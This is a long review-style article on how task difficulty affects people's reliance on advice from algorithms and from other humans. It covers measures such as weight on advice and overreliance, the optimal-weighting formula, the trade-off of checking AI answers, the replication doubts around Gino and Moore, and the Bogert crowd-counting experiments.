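# Task difficulty and reliance on algorithmic advice in experiments

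## How reliance is measured, and what a harder task should change

Reliance on algorithmic advice is how much people let a computer program's output, such as a forecast, a suggested diagnosis or a chatbot's answer, shape their decisions. Psychologists first studied how people use advice from one another, and researchers in human–computer interaction later applied the same experiments to advice from algorithms. Researchers in both fields commonly find that people rely more on advice as a task gets harder. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a mathematical model of how workers use AI, summarise the evidence the same way and add that this happens even when the AI is less accurate on the harder tasks.

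On a daily commute, a driver will probably trust their own estimate of the travel time over a navigation app's. Before a long drive through an unfamiliar country, the same driver may simply accept the app's estimate. That is sensible if the app is as accurate there as at home, because only the driver's own guess has become much worse. But the app may also have poor data on those roads, making its estimate less reliable too. Similarly, people who rely on an AI when a task is hard could be weighing their own error rate and the effort of checking against the AI's error rate. They could also be following a rule of thumb to defer whenever a task is hard, which works only as long as the AI does not fail on the same cases.

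### Measuring reliance

Most of the evidence comes from the judge-advisor experiment, in which a person answers a question, sees advice, and then answers again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the design to research on human advice and dates the surge in versions with an AI adviser to around 2020. The design is now close to standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies, and in 20 of them participants decided before they saw the AI's advice. Without that first answer, an experimenter cannot tell whether someone who agrees with the AI changed their mind or already held that view.

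Where the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the driver guesses 200 minutes, the app gives 300, and the driver plans for 270. The weight is 70/100, or 0.7. A weight of 0 means the driver ignored the app, and a weight of 1 means the driver adopted its figure. A mean of 0.4 across many people can come from everyone moving 40% of the way toward the advice, or from 40% of people adopting it and the rest ignoring it.

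The ratio is also unreliable when the first answer is close to the advice. A driver who guesses 298 and ends on 303 gets a weight of 2.5 for a small change. Researchers therefore discard small gaps and cut off extreme values, and these choices affect the results. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) left out gaps of less than five units, limited the ratios to the range from 0 to 1, and found average weights of 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. A single fit to the pooled data, in which rounds with large gaps count for more, gave 0.65 for the company's AI and 0.55 for the personal one. The intervals around these two estimates are wide and overlap, but the level of measured reliance clearly depends on the method. This is a particular problem for research on difficulty because harder questions tend to scatter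 people's first answers more widely. The gaps then grow, and a measure that is sensitive to gap size may change for that reason alone.

When answers are either right or wrong, researchers measure reliance with counts such as the switch fraction, the share of cases in which a person who first disagreed with the AI changes to its answer. Cases of agreement provide little information about reliance. In a pre-study with ten students, *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) found that nobody changed an answer that the advice had confirmed, and the main experiment then showed advice only when it contradicted the participant's answer.

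Unlike the switch fraction, overreliance and underreliance take into account whether the AI was right. Overreliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and studies usually report it as a share of the AI's wrong answers. Underreliance means rejecting the AI's answer when it is right. Of the 22 studies in the review, 13 measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance. The overreliance formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix instead divides by all cases of initial disagreement, which can give a very different percentage for the same behaviour. Some recent studies use two stricter measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was first wrong and the AI right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where the person was first right and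 the AI wrong.

### Three meanings of "harder"

Raees and Papangelis observe that studies of reliance often do not account for task difficulty. In those that do, "difficulty" can refer to three separate changes.

On a harder task, the person may make more mistakes, checking whether an AI answer is right may take more time and effort, or the AI may make more mistakes. Shared difficulty here means the extent to which the cases that are hard for a person are also hard for the AI.

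These changes often occur together, but not always. An anagram can take ten minutes to solve, while a suggested solution takes a second to check. A claim about what an out-of-print book says is easy to state but slow to verify. Experiments also differ in which change they mainly produce. Bigger crowds in photographs led people to give more weight to an algorithm's count, and they mainly make the viewer's own estimate less accurate. Bigger mazes led people to accept more of an AI's wrong answers, and they mainly make the AI's answer slower to check. Each of the three changes should affect a sensible person's reliance on the AI differently.

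### The weight that minimises error

For numerical answers there is an exact solution. Let s_h be the typical error of the person and s_a that of the adviser (strictly, the root-mean-square error, on the assumption that neither runs consistently high or low). Let r be the correlation between the two errors: 0 if they are unrelated, and close to 1 if person and adviser tend to miss in the same direction on the same cases. A final answer that puts weight w on the advice has an error equal to (1 − w) times the person's error plus w times the adviser's. The mean square of that error is

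(1 − w)²·s_h² + w²·s_a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_h·s_a

At the minimum the slope with respect to w is zero:

−2(1 − w)·s_h² + 2w·s_a² + 2(1 − 2w)·r·s_h·s_a = 0

Collecting the terms in w gives the best weight:

w = (s_h² − r·s_h·s_a) / (s_h² + s_a² − 2r·s_h·s_a)

The result is an old one in economics. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, credits it to Bates and Granger's 1969 work on merging pairs of forecasts.

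With r = 0, the best weight on the app for the trip to work is 100/200, or 0.5, because the driver and the app both miss by about 10 minutes. Abroad, the driver misses by 30 minutes and the app still misses by 10, so the weight rises to 900/1,000, or 0.9. If the app has poor data abroad and also misses by 30, the weight is 900/1,800, which is 0.5 again. In that case the driver has no reason to rely on the app more than on the trip to work, even though the drive is much harder.

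A harder task justifies more reliance on advice only if it increases the person's error proportionally more than the adviser's. If the app's error doubles to 20 minutes while the driver's triples to 30, the best weight on the app's advice rises to 0.69, even though the app has got worse. But someone whose error is 20 against an adviser's 5 should give the advice a weight of 0.94, and if a harder task raises those errors to 40 and 15, the weight should fall to 0.88, even though the person's error grew by more in absolute terms.

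When two sources are equally accurate, the best weight stays at 0.5 whatever the correlation (r) between their errors, but combining them gains less as r rises. Two errors of 30 average out to about 21 if they are unrelated, but only to about 28 if r is 0.8. When one source is better, a positive correlation shifts the best weight further towards it. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that the best weights fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when r exceeds the smaller error divided by the larger. With errors of 30 and 10, that happens when r is above one third, and the driver should then in theory move past the app's figure. A negative correlation makes even a poor adviser useful, because the errors tend to cancel. In an example from The Economics Network's *Forecast Combination*, the second forecast has six times the error variance of the first, but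 its best weight is still 0.25 because r is −0.6. If the errors were unrelated, it would be 0.14.

Right-or-wrong questions follow the same logic. Suppose there are two possible answers, the AI is right 80% of the time, and the errors of person and AI are unrelated. If the person is right 90% of the time, the AI is right in only 31% of their disagreements. If the person's accuracy drops to 60% on harder questions, the AI is right in 73% of disagreements, and switching becomes the better choice. If the AI's accuracy also drops to 60%, the two are equally likely to be right when they disagree.

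All this assumes that people know the error rates, which they usually have to guess. Claeskens and colleagues show that estimating the weights adds error, so a plain average often does better than a supposedly optimal mix. This is a reason to be cautious about weighting when nobody knows how accurate the AI is on hard cases. But imperfect weighting can still help. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, compare weighting with averaging and with picking one of the two answers. They find that someone whose error is 1.5 times the adviser's still does better by weighting than by averaging, even after misjudging the difference in ability by 50% in either direction.

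A driver whose rule of thumb is to give the app a weight of 0.9 on every hard trip does as well as possible where the app misses by 10 minutes. Where the app misses by 30, the formula gives a typical error of 27 minutes for that weight, against 21 for a plain average. Using the 0.9 weight is still a little better than ignoring the app.

### When checking is worth its cost

The formula treats the two answers as fixed. Often a person can also spend effort to find out whether the AI is right, and then a different rule applies. Checking is worthwhile if

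(chance the AI is wrong) × (chance checking catches it) × (loss from an error) > checking cost

Someone might ask an AI what notice period a contract sets, where acting on a wrong answer would do 100 units of harm, measured on the same scale as the effort of checking. If the contract is two pages long, the AI is seldom wrong and a quick read will find most mistakes. If it is eighty pages long and full of legal jargon, the AI may be just as reliable while the reader struggles. If its clauses contradict each other, both the AI and the reader may get the answer wrong.

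| Case | AI is wrong | Checking catches it | Expected gain from checking | Checking cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 5 | Check |
| Hard for the person only | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 20 | Accept |
| Hard for both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 20 | Check |

So it is sensible for a reader to stop checking with the long contract but not with the contradictory one. Stakes matter as much as difficulty. If the loss were 10 instead of 100, checking would not be worthwhile in any of the three cases. This matters for experiments in which the participants are crowd workers who stand to lose a small bonus.

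Huang and colleagues give the rule a fuller form, which they call the verification surplus. Their worker must redo the task after catching an error, so catching one is worth less on hard tasks, where redoing the work takes more effort and is less likely to produce a right answer. In one version of the model, as difficulty rises from 0 to 1, the worker's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, the AI's falls from 100% to 30%, and checking takes steadily more effort. For a worker of middling efficiency (0.5 in their notation) who is poor at spotting errors (0.2), their formulas imply that checking is worthwhile only at difficulties between about 0.23 and 0.63. Below that range, the AI makes too few errors to be worth looking for. Above it, checking takes too much effort and a redone answer is too likely to be wrong, so the worker accepts everything, even though the AI is right less than 56% of the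 time. The worker's employer, who loses more from mistakes, may well object, but the worker's reasoning is sound. A task that is hard for both the worker and the AI is therefore a reason to check only if checking still works.

### Why measured overreliance can rise without a mistake

Suppose the contract reader follows the rule in all three cases and never rejects a correct answer after checking it. On the easy contract, the reader checks and misses one error in ten, so an experimenter would record 10% overreliance. On the contract that is hard only for the reader, the reader accepts every answer, including the wrong ones, so overreliance is 100%. On the contract that is hard for both the reader and the AI, it is 50%. Measured overreliance is higher on both hard contracts even though the reader chose correctly each time, and it is highest where the AI was as accurate as on the easy contract.

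A reader who stops checking whenever a contract looks hard would score 100% on both hard contracts. When the contract is hard only for the reader, this rule of thumb leads to the same behaviour as careful calculation, so counting accepted errors cannot distinguish the two. When the contract is hard for both, the behaviour differs, and the rule of thumb costs 50 on average, whereas checking would have cost 45.

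Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to a contradiction in the usual practice. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. Yet researchers who count errors in the same experiments report overreliance, because most of the loss comes from wrong advice that people accepted. Guo, Wu and colleagues propose comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. A person overrelies if, when the person and the AI disagree, they follow the AI more often than that decision-maker would. Guo, Wu and colleagues then divide the lost performance into the part due to following the AI too often or too seldom overall and the part due to following it in the wrong cases.

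A good score on the conventional measures can also mislead. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes two hypothetical people who can tell perfectly when an AI is right and follow it only then. Neither overrelies or underrelies to any real extent, but one reaches 82% accuracy and the other 55%. Both accept all of the AI's correct answers, so the difference must come from what they do after rejecting a wrong one. The paper recommends judging the strategy a person follows, given what they could expect of the AI, rather than judging each choice by its outcome.

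*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026), a simulation from August 2026, shows that overreliance and the losses from errors can diverge widely. In the simulation, 400 artificial agents faced a series of tasks. They could solve each task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or verify it, and they learned from experience how good the AI was. Biswas measured overreliance as the average severity of the errors that agents took on by using the AI unchecked, counting a wrong answer as 1 and a partly correct one as 0.5. He measured losses as regret, the value an agent lost compared with the best available choice.

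Overreliance rose with task difficulty, from 0.032 to 0.119 with the good AI and from 0.071 to 0.280 with the poor one. On hard tasks, the poor AI therefore produced more than twice as much overreliance as the good one, but less regret (0.167 against 0.441). Biswas explains that agents with the good AI deferred too much and hardly ever stood by their own correct answers, whereas agents with the poor AI had little to lose by deferring, because they would have done badly alone. Biswas also proves that a perfectly calibrated agent can show overreliance. If an AI is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and accepting its answers is the best policy, the agent's overreliance is 0.15 and its regret is zero.

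This work had no human participants, and Biswas did not fit the model to behavioural data, so the figures are not estimates of how large these effects are in people. The proof is more certain because it depends only on the definitions.

### What to ask of an experiment

When an experiment finds that people relied more on an AI for harder tasks, judging whether they were right to requires knowing whether the AI's accuracy changed with difficulty and whether participants could tell.

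If the AI's accuracy held steady as the task got harder, and participants knew this from a stated figure or from feedback after each answer, then under the formula they were right to rely on it more. If they had no way of knowing, they were still right to do so, but perhaps only by luck, since a rule of thumb would have produced the same behaviour. An AI that gets worse on hard cases provides a more revealing test. Participants who can see the decline and still defer more are making a mistake, unless checking takes too much time or effort to be worthwhile and their own answers are even worse. Participants who cannot see the decline may be reasoning well from a false belief about the AI, and they need better information. If the AI is equally accurate at every level of difficulty, as is common when researchers write the advice themselves, the experiment cannot distinguish participants who judge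 carefully from those who always defer when a task looks hard.

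## Advice from other people: the first experiments and a failed replication

Psychologists studied how task difficulty affects reliance on human advisers before anyone asked the same question about algorithms. *Effects of task difficulty on use of advice* (Gino and Moore, 2007), the study that later work on algorithms cites for the effect, reported that people give advice too much weight on hard tasks and too little on easy ones. A replication later failed to confirm these results. Independent studies give some support to the idea that people use more advice on harder tasks, but much less to the idea that they use too much.

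### Guessing weights from blurry photographs

Participants guessed people's weights from photographs, some clear and some blurry. They then saw another participant's guess and answered again. In the first study the advice appeared automatically, and in the second, participants had to click a button to see it. According to *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter that reviews this research, they clicked on almost every trial, even when the photograph was clear, and they used the advice about as much as participants who had no choice about seeing it.

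The samples were small. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) lists 25 participants for the first study and 40 for the second, with average weights on advice of 0.59 and 0.52 for clear and blurry photographs combined. The figure of 25 may be a mistake, because the same table describes the sample as 42% women and 86% students, and those percentages give whole numbers of people in a sample of 50 but not in one of 25.

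Gino and Moore used equal weighting, or 0.5, as their benchmark for whether people gave advice too much or too little weight, at both levels of difficulty. The adviser was another participant doing the same task, so a blurry photograph was blurry for both. Bednarik and Schultze describe averaging as the correct strategy when judge and adviser come from the same population and there is no valid information about which is better.

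Suppose people typically miss by 10 kg on clear photographs and by 20 kg on blurry ones. The best weight to give advice is the same for both, but advice helps more on the blurry photographs. Averaging two estimates with unrelated errors reduces the typical error by about 6 kg on blurry photographs and about 3 kg on clear ones. A sensible participant might therefore go to more trouble to get advice about a blurry photograph, but should not give that advice more weight after seeing it.

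People may give more weight to advice on harder tasks simply because they have noticed that the adviser is the better judge of them. In Gino and Moore's experiments the adviser had no such advantage, so if people gave more weight to advice about blurry photographs, that would suggest they were following a rule of thumb.

### The replication

By November 2024, Moore was "unsure what to think about the truth or replicability of the paper's claims". He wrote this on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors record who collected the data for their joint papers and who still has that data. Moore believes that Gino collected, entered and analysed the data for both studies. He never had access to the raw data and does not have the data needed to reproduce the published results. He also links to a replication that "fails to confirm the results".

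Moore does not describe the replication's design or give its numbers, so it is hard to tell what the failure means. The weight on advice may not have risen with difficulty at all. Or it may have risen without passing 0.5, in which case people do use more advice on hard tasks but not too much. A small replication could also have missed a real effect. Two studies with a few dozen participants each were not strong evidence that people give advice a weight below 0.5 on easy tasks and above 0.5 on hard ones, and after a failed replication they are not enough to support that claim.

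### Counting coins

Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, used the same blurring method with a different task. They recruited 94 people in a Chinese university library and showed them six photographs of a glass filled with coins. The photographs were blurry for 49 participants and clear for 45. Everyone practised on two pictures and learned the true counts. They then estimated the number of coins in each photograph, rated their confidence, saw advice and estimated again. Estimates within 10% of the true number earned them a small prize.

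The average weight on advice was 0.45 for blurry photographs and 0.36 for clear ones, a difference in the same direction as Gino and Moore's. But even participants with blurry photographs moved less than halfway to the advice, so difficulty brought them closer to the right weight by the 0.5 benchmark. The evidence is fairly weak, because the difference only just reached statistical significance and it is not certain that blurring made people's first estimates less accurate (p = 0.07).

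Wang and Du measured confidence and trust separately, which helps to show why the weight rose. On a scale from 0 to 6, average confidence was 3.01 with blurry photographs and 3.52 with clear ones. Trust in the advice was almost the same, at 3.40 with blurry photographs and 3.37 with clear ones. Wang and Du then estimated how much of the effect of blurring passed through each attitude, and found a significant path through confidence but no significant one through trust. The path through confidence was small, since multiplying their coefficients gives about 0.025, out of a total difference in weight of about 0.09.

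Trust did not change when the photographs were blurry, although participants who believed that the adviser had seen the same blurry photograph should have trusted the advice less. Perhaps they did not think about the adviser's difficulties, but they may also have had good reason to think that the adviser had none. In an earlier study in the same paper, Wang and Du set the advice 20% above or below the true count. If they did the same here, blurring had no effect on the quality of the advice. They also mention an informal survey in which most participants took the adviser to be the experimenter. The survey seems to concern their other studies, but anyone who made the same assumption in this one had a sound reason to rely on the advice more when the photographs were blurry.

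The adviser's apparent skill made a much bigger difference than blurring did. In a third study with coins, the weight was 0.51 when Wang and Du described the adviser as trained and 0.20 when they described the adviser as untrained. The trained adviser's figures were also more accurate, which may explain some of that gap.

*Context of advice* cites another result in the same direction. Yonah and Kessler (2021) asked people to judge the movement of dots on a screen. People were more willing to take advice when the display had no correct answer than when it had one that they could identify about 67% of the time. The extra reliance could not affect their accuracy, because there was no correct answer for an adviser to know.

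### Judging faces

The most recent of these studies had more mixed results. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, Phillips, Weidemann and colleagues (2025) showed 24 faces to 177 people in Australia. Each participant estimated the age of every face and, in a separate round, rated how trustworthy it looked from 0 to 100. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, 154 for age and 199 for trustworthiness, but participants did not know where it came from.

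Phillips and colleagues measured difficulty in two ways. After both rounds, participants rated how hard each task had been. The researchers also calculated what they call "actual difficulty", the distance between a participant's first estimate and the advice. They then correlated both measures, and confidence, with the weight on advice.

| | Age | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight on advice | 0.54 | 0.39 |
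| Correlation of weight with perceived difficulty | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Correlation of weight with distance from the advice | 0.37 | −0.16 |
| Correlation of weight with confidence | −0.06 | −0.03 |

In both tasks, people who found the task harder took slightly more advice. The correlations with confidence were too small to distinguish from zero, which is at odds with Wang and Du's explanation, but participants rated their confidence only once, at the end, so this is not a strong test. Difficulty also cannot explain why participants gave less weight to advice about trustworthiness than to advice about age, since they rated trustworthiness as harder to judge.

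The study's most striking result is that the correlations with distance had opposite signs for age and trustworthiness, but this is weak evidence about difficulty. An average of 154 people's guesses is usually close to a face's true age, so someone far from the advice has probably made a large error. The advice was the same for everyone, so people with larger errors had more to gain from it. People following the formula for the best weight would therefore also produce a positive correlation for age. Trustworthiness has no correct answer, and participants agreed much less about it. Someone far from the average has an unusual opinion but may not find the question hard. The negative correlation may only mean that people with unusual opinions tended to keep them.

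Distance can also directly affect how much weight people give advice. *Context of advice* notes that some experimenters reported less weight on more distant advice and others reported more. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) found that people gave the most weight to advice at a moderate distance. A measure of difficulty based on distance therefore partly captures how people react to disagreement.

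### What the meta-analysis can add

Few studies have tested the effect of difficulty directly, and Bailey and colleagues did not examine it in their summary of the field, which combined 129 data sets with 17,296 participants. They found an average weight on advice of 0.39 and examined twelve possible influences on it, including the adviser's apparent quality, payment for accuracy, and the participants' age and confidence. They mention difficulty only when discussing other research, where they cite Gino and Moore.

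Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis came closest to testing difficulty when it compared questions that have a single correct answer with questions that are subjective or uncertain, such as stock forecasts. When participants had no information suggesting that the adviser was good or bad, they gave advice a weight of 0.55 on subjective or uncertain questions and 0.35 on questions with one correct answer. Bailey and colleagues suggest that people may feel less knowledgeable about uncertain questions, or may see agreement with others as the way to settle a matter of opinion, which is unrelated to difficulty. The study of faces, which shares three authors with the meta-analysis, found the opposite pattern. Its participants gave more weight to advice about age than to advice about trustworthiness.

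Differences in difficulty may distort comparisons between experiments. Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, discuss an experiment in which Japanese students took more advice than French students. Some of the questions concerned Western history, such as the year the Empire State Building was finished, and the Japanese students' first answers were much less accurate. Schultze and Chen argue that the two groups may have differed in how hard they found the questions rather than in their cultural attitudes to advice. They treat the effect of difficulty as established, citing research from 2020 and 2021, including the experiments on counting crowds, but not Gino and Moore.

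Schultze and Chen also designed a task that would allow a cleaner test. Participants estimate a quantity from several imperfect measurements of it, and the experimenter decides how many measurements the participant and the adviser each receive. If they receive the same number, the best weight to give the advice is 0.5. An experimenter could make the task harder by giving both fewer measurements, and could tell participants so. The best weight would stay at 0.5, and participants would have no reason to think that the adviser had an advantage. Schultze and Chen used the task to compare participants in Germany and China. The Chinese participants took more advice, but still less than they should have.

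### Feeling worse than others

People may underestimate how much an adviser is struggling, which would explain why they rely more on one who is struggling as much as they are. In 1999 the psychologist Justin Kruger found that people rate themselves above average at easy abilities and below average at difficult ones. For example, someone who cannot juggle may think they are worse at it than other people, although most people cannot juggle either.

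This finding has held up better than Gino and Moore's. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022) confirmed it in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, a preregistered replication of Kruger's first study with 756 online workers in the United States. However, the finding concerns how people compare themselves with others, not how they use advice.

If people carry the same beliefs into an advice experiment, they will behave as Gino and Moore described. Suppose again that both participant and adviser miss by 10 kg on clear photographs and by 20 kg on blurry ones. On the clear photographs, the participant feels better than average and assumes that the adviser misses by 12 kg, so the best weight on the advice seems to be 0.41. On the blurry ones, the participant feels worse than average and assumes that the adviser misses by only 16 kg, so the best weight seems to be 0.61. The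 participant combines the two guesses sensibly but starts from a false belief about the adviser.

The belief is understandable because people experience their own difficulty directly and have to imagine everyone else's. It also does little harm in this example. Assuming unrelated errors, a weight of 0.61 on the blurry photographs gives a typical error of about 14.5 kg, compared with 14.1 kg for a plain average, so participants would be unlikely to notice the mistake from their results.

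A rival explanation, which Hütter and Ache (2016) discuss in *Seeking advice*, is that people favour their own answers because they know their own reasons and not the adviser's. On a hard task they have fewer reasons of their own, so this advantage shrinks even if they don't feel worse at the task than the adviser. If it disappeared, people would presumably treat the two answers as equals and give the advice a weight of about 0.5, with no reason to give it more.

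The two explanations therefore differ on whether people overweight advice on hard tasks. Wang and Du's average weight of 0.45 is compatible with both. Weights above 0.5 would favour the explanation that people believe they are worse than others at hard tasks. But the evidence that people give such weights to an adviser who is only as well placed as they are comes from Gino and Moore's experiments, which are now in doubt.

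Neither explanation fully accounts for how people use advice. *Context of advice* describes experiments in which Trouche and colleagues (2018) secretly swapped people's estimates with the advice. People still favoured whichever number they believed was theirs, although their reasons had not changed. According to the same chapter, Soll and Mannes (2011) found that people gave advice too little weight even by their own assessment of how good the adviser was. Beliefs about relative ability may explain why the weight changes with difficulty, but they do not fully explain why it is usually low.

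The belief that an adviser copes better on hard tasks may be correct when the adviser is an algorithm. A blurry photograph is not necessarily hard for software, and people are right to rely more on a program that handles blur well. But if the program's error grows in the same proportion as the person's, relying on it more is the same mistake as with a human adviser. People cannot tell which is the case from how hard they find the photograph.

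## Counting people in photographs

In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran three experiments on counting people in photographs of crowds. They showed everyone the same advice and changed only whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or from other people. They preregistered all three experiments, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Participants gave more weight to both kinds of advice when the crowd was bigger, and the increase was slightly larger when they thought the advice came from an algorithm.

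### The photographs and the advice

Each participant saw ten photographs showing between 15 and 5,000 people. Five were hard, and each of the five easy ones was a bottom corner of a hard one, enlarged to the same size. Even an easy photograph could be difficult, because a quarter of a photograph of 5,000 people may still show more than 1,000. But participants took longer over the hard photographs, made larger errors, and rated their confidence about 0.6 points lower on a scale from 1 to 4.

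All three were judge-advisor experiments in which participants estimated the size of the crowd. The label attributed the advice either to "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or to the average guess of 5,000 other people. The advised number was the same under both labels, so any difference in how participants used it was due to the label.

In experiment 1, each participant saw only one of the two labels, and the advice was always the true count. In experiment 2, each participant saw both labels, each on five photographs, and the advice was again always the true count. In experiment 3, each participant saw only one label, but for half of the photographs the advice was twice the true count.

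Participants earned $1.50, and the most accurate fifth received another 50 cents. Participants knew about the bonus but not its size. They never learned the correct answers, so they had no feedback on how good the advice was.

### Two effects of difficulty

Harder tasks could raise the weight people put on advice whatever its label, which is a difficulty effect. They could also raise it more under the algorithm label than under the crowd label, which is a difficulty-by-source effect. Only the second effect would show that harder tasks push people towards algorithms in particular.

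Bogert and colleagues found both effects, but the difficulty effect was about four times as large as the other. The figures below come from the paper's supplement, which Eric Bogert reprinted in a dissertation, *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms as Tasks Become More Difficult* (2021).

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 530 | 514 | 456 |
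| Average weight on advice | 0.487 | 0.525 | 0.451 |
| Rise on hard photographs (simplest model) | 0.150 | 0.139 | 0.160 |
| Rise from the algorithm label (simplest model) | 0.114 | 0.069 | 0.135 |
| Extra rise for the algorithm label on hard photographs (fullest model) | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.037 |

The coefficients also give the weight that a participant of average accuracy would put on each kind of advice. In experiment 1, the weight on the crowd's advice rises from 0.36 on easy photographs to 0.50 on hard ones, and the weight on the algorithm's advice rises from 0.46 to 0.63. The increase for the crowd is almost four-fifths as large as the increase for the algorithm.

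Reports of the study tend to merge the two effects. A University of Georgia press release, *People may trust computers more than advice from humans*, describes people turning to the algorithm as the crowds in the photographs grew, instead of counting for themselves or following other people. ScienceAlert reported that volunteers relied "more and more" on the computer. Neither mentions that participants also relied more and more on advice from other people.

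The extra rise for the algorithm only just reached statistical significance in each experiment, but it was almost the same size in three separate samples, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The effect is small, though. If someone's first guess is 500 below the advice, an extra weight of 0.037 moves the final answer by about 18 people.

The label's own effect was larger, and it appeared on easy photographs as well as hard ones. For a participant of average accuracy in experiment 2, Bogert and colleagues' model gives the algorithm an advantage of about 0.05 on easy photographs and 0.09 on hard ones. They conclude that people used the two sources equally on easy photographs, because the label's coefficient there was only 0.027 and not significant. But their model lets the label's effect vary with accuracy, so that coefficient applies only to participants whose first guesses were the least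 accurate.

People may raise the algorithm's weight by more because they expect difficulty to impair a machine less than a person. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), participants watched a person or a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern. The two performed identically. Participants rated how confident each seemed, from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, each step towards a fainter pattern lowered the person's apparent confidence by 0.78 points and the robot's by 0.43. In a second experiment with more machine-like behaviour, the drops were 1.32 and 0.64 points. Someone who thinks this way about counting crowds would have a reason to turn to the algorithm on hard photographs. The comparison is loose, though, because Colombatto and Fleming asked about one person's confidence, not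 the accuracy of an average of 5,000 guesses.

### When the advice was always right

In experiments 1 and 2, a participant who adopted every piece of advice would have given ten perfect answers. The average weights of 0.487 and 0.525 on the advice were therefore too low for both easy and hard photographs. Participants moved closer to the best response when they gave the advice more weight on hard photographs. These two experiments cannot show overreliance because none of the advice was wrong.

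Participants did not know that the advice was perfect, so the low weights do not prove that they reasoned badly. If errors are unrelated, the formula for the best weight gives 0.46 for someone who believes that the algorithm's typical error is 1.08 times their own, and 0.63 for someone who believes that it is 0.77 times their own. Participants in experiment 1 thus behaved as if harder photographs raised the ratio of their own error to the algorithm's by about 40%.

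This belief is plausible given how badly people count large crowds. In *A Study of Human Gaze Behavior During Visual Crowd Counting*, Annadi, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave ten students 30 seconds to count the people in each of 30 photographs. The photographs came from a collection that Bogert and colleagues also cite as their source. For the ten smallest crowds, with 65 to 443 people, the students' typical error was about 42% of the true number. For the next fifteen, with 703 to 4,609 people, it was about 64%, or 1.5 times as large. If an algorithm's percentage error stayed the same, that would justify roughly the increase in weight that Bogert and colleagues' participants gave to algorithmic advice.

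Real programs were also much better than people at this task. Annadi and colleagues report that a leading program of the time missed by an average of 86 people on the collection's test photographs, while the best of the ten students missed by an average of 1,025 on the 30 photographs in the study. The two sets of photographs differ, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. A participant who knew this would have given the algorithm far more weight than 0.63.

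Lower confidence seems to explain part of the difficulty effect, as it did in Wang and Du's experiment with coins. When Bogert and colleagues added first-guess confidence and other controls to their model, the difficulty effect under the crowd label fell from 0.132 to 0.081 in experiment 1 and from 0.120 to 0.089 in experiment 2. The remaining effect may be a response to larger errors. Bogert and colleagues controlled for accuracy, but measured it by ranking each participant against the others who saw the same photograph. Someone in the middle of the ranking can be much further from the truth on a hard photograph than on an easy one, and the control does not capture that difference.

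The averages may also hide a mixture of strategies. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, describe earlier work by Soll and Larrick in which weights clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1. The weights in the crowd experiments may have clustered too. Their standard deviation was about 0.37 in experiments 1 and 2, compared with 0.29 for weights spread evenly between 0 and 1. In many answers, people therefore probably adopted the advice almost fully or hardly at all, although some of the spread comes from people who moved past the advice. The rise on hard photographs may be partly due to more people copying the advice outright.

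Bogert and colleagues excluded anyone who always adopted or always ignored the advice, reasoning that such people were probably not paying attention. This removed 14 people from experiment 1 and 67 from experiment 2. Several of the 67 had emailed to explain that they read "note the source of the advice" as an instruction to write the advice down. The exclusion is reasonable, but always adopting the advice was also the best possible strategy in these two experiments.

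### When half the advice was twice the true number

Experiment 3 is the most informative of the three because following the advice could now lead participants to a wrong answer. They gave less weight to the doubled numbers than to the true ones when the photographs were easy, but did not distinguish between the two when the photographs were hard.

The calculation uses three coefficients from the fullest model in the supplement. On easy photographs, people gave true advice 0.114 more weight than doubled advice when the advice carried the crowd label. The difference was 0.035 larger with the algorithm label, at 0.149. On hard photographs, the difference was 0.146 smaller under either label.

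| Extra weight on true advice compared with doubled advice | Easy photographs | Hard photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm label | 0.149 | 0.003 |
| Crowd label | 0.114 | −0.032 |

The figures for hard photographs are uncertain by a few hundredths, so the small negative number does not mean that participants preferred wrong advice from the crowd. The model also assumes that difficulty reduced the difference equally under both labels, which may not be exactly true. But difficulty clearly reduced the difference, with a 95% confidence interval for the reduction from 0.111 to 0.181.

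Bogert and colleagues had predicted this result in one of their preregistered hypotheses, which was that poor advice would reduce reliance more on easy questions than on hard ones. In the main paper, they mention the result briefly, as evidence that people are "sensitive to both difficulty and quality in tandem". They place more emphasis on the finding that people penalised an algorithm more than a crowd for poor advice. That difference is the additional 0.035, which on hard photographs only brings the algorithm's penalty to about zero.

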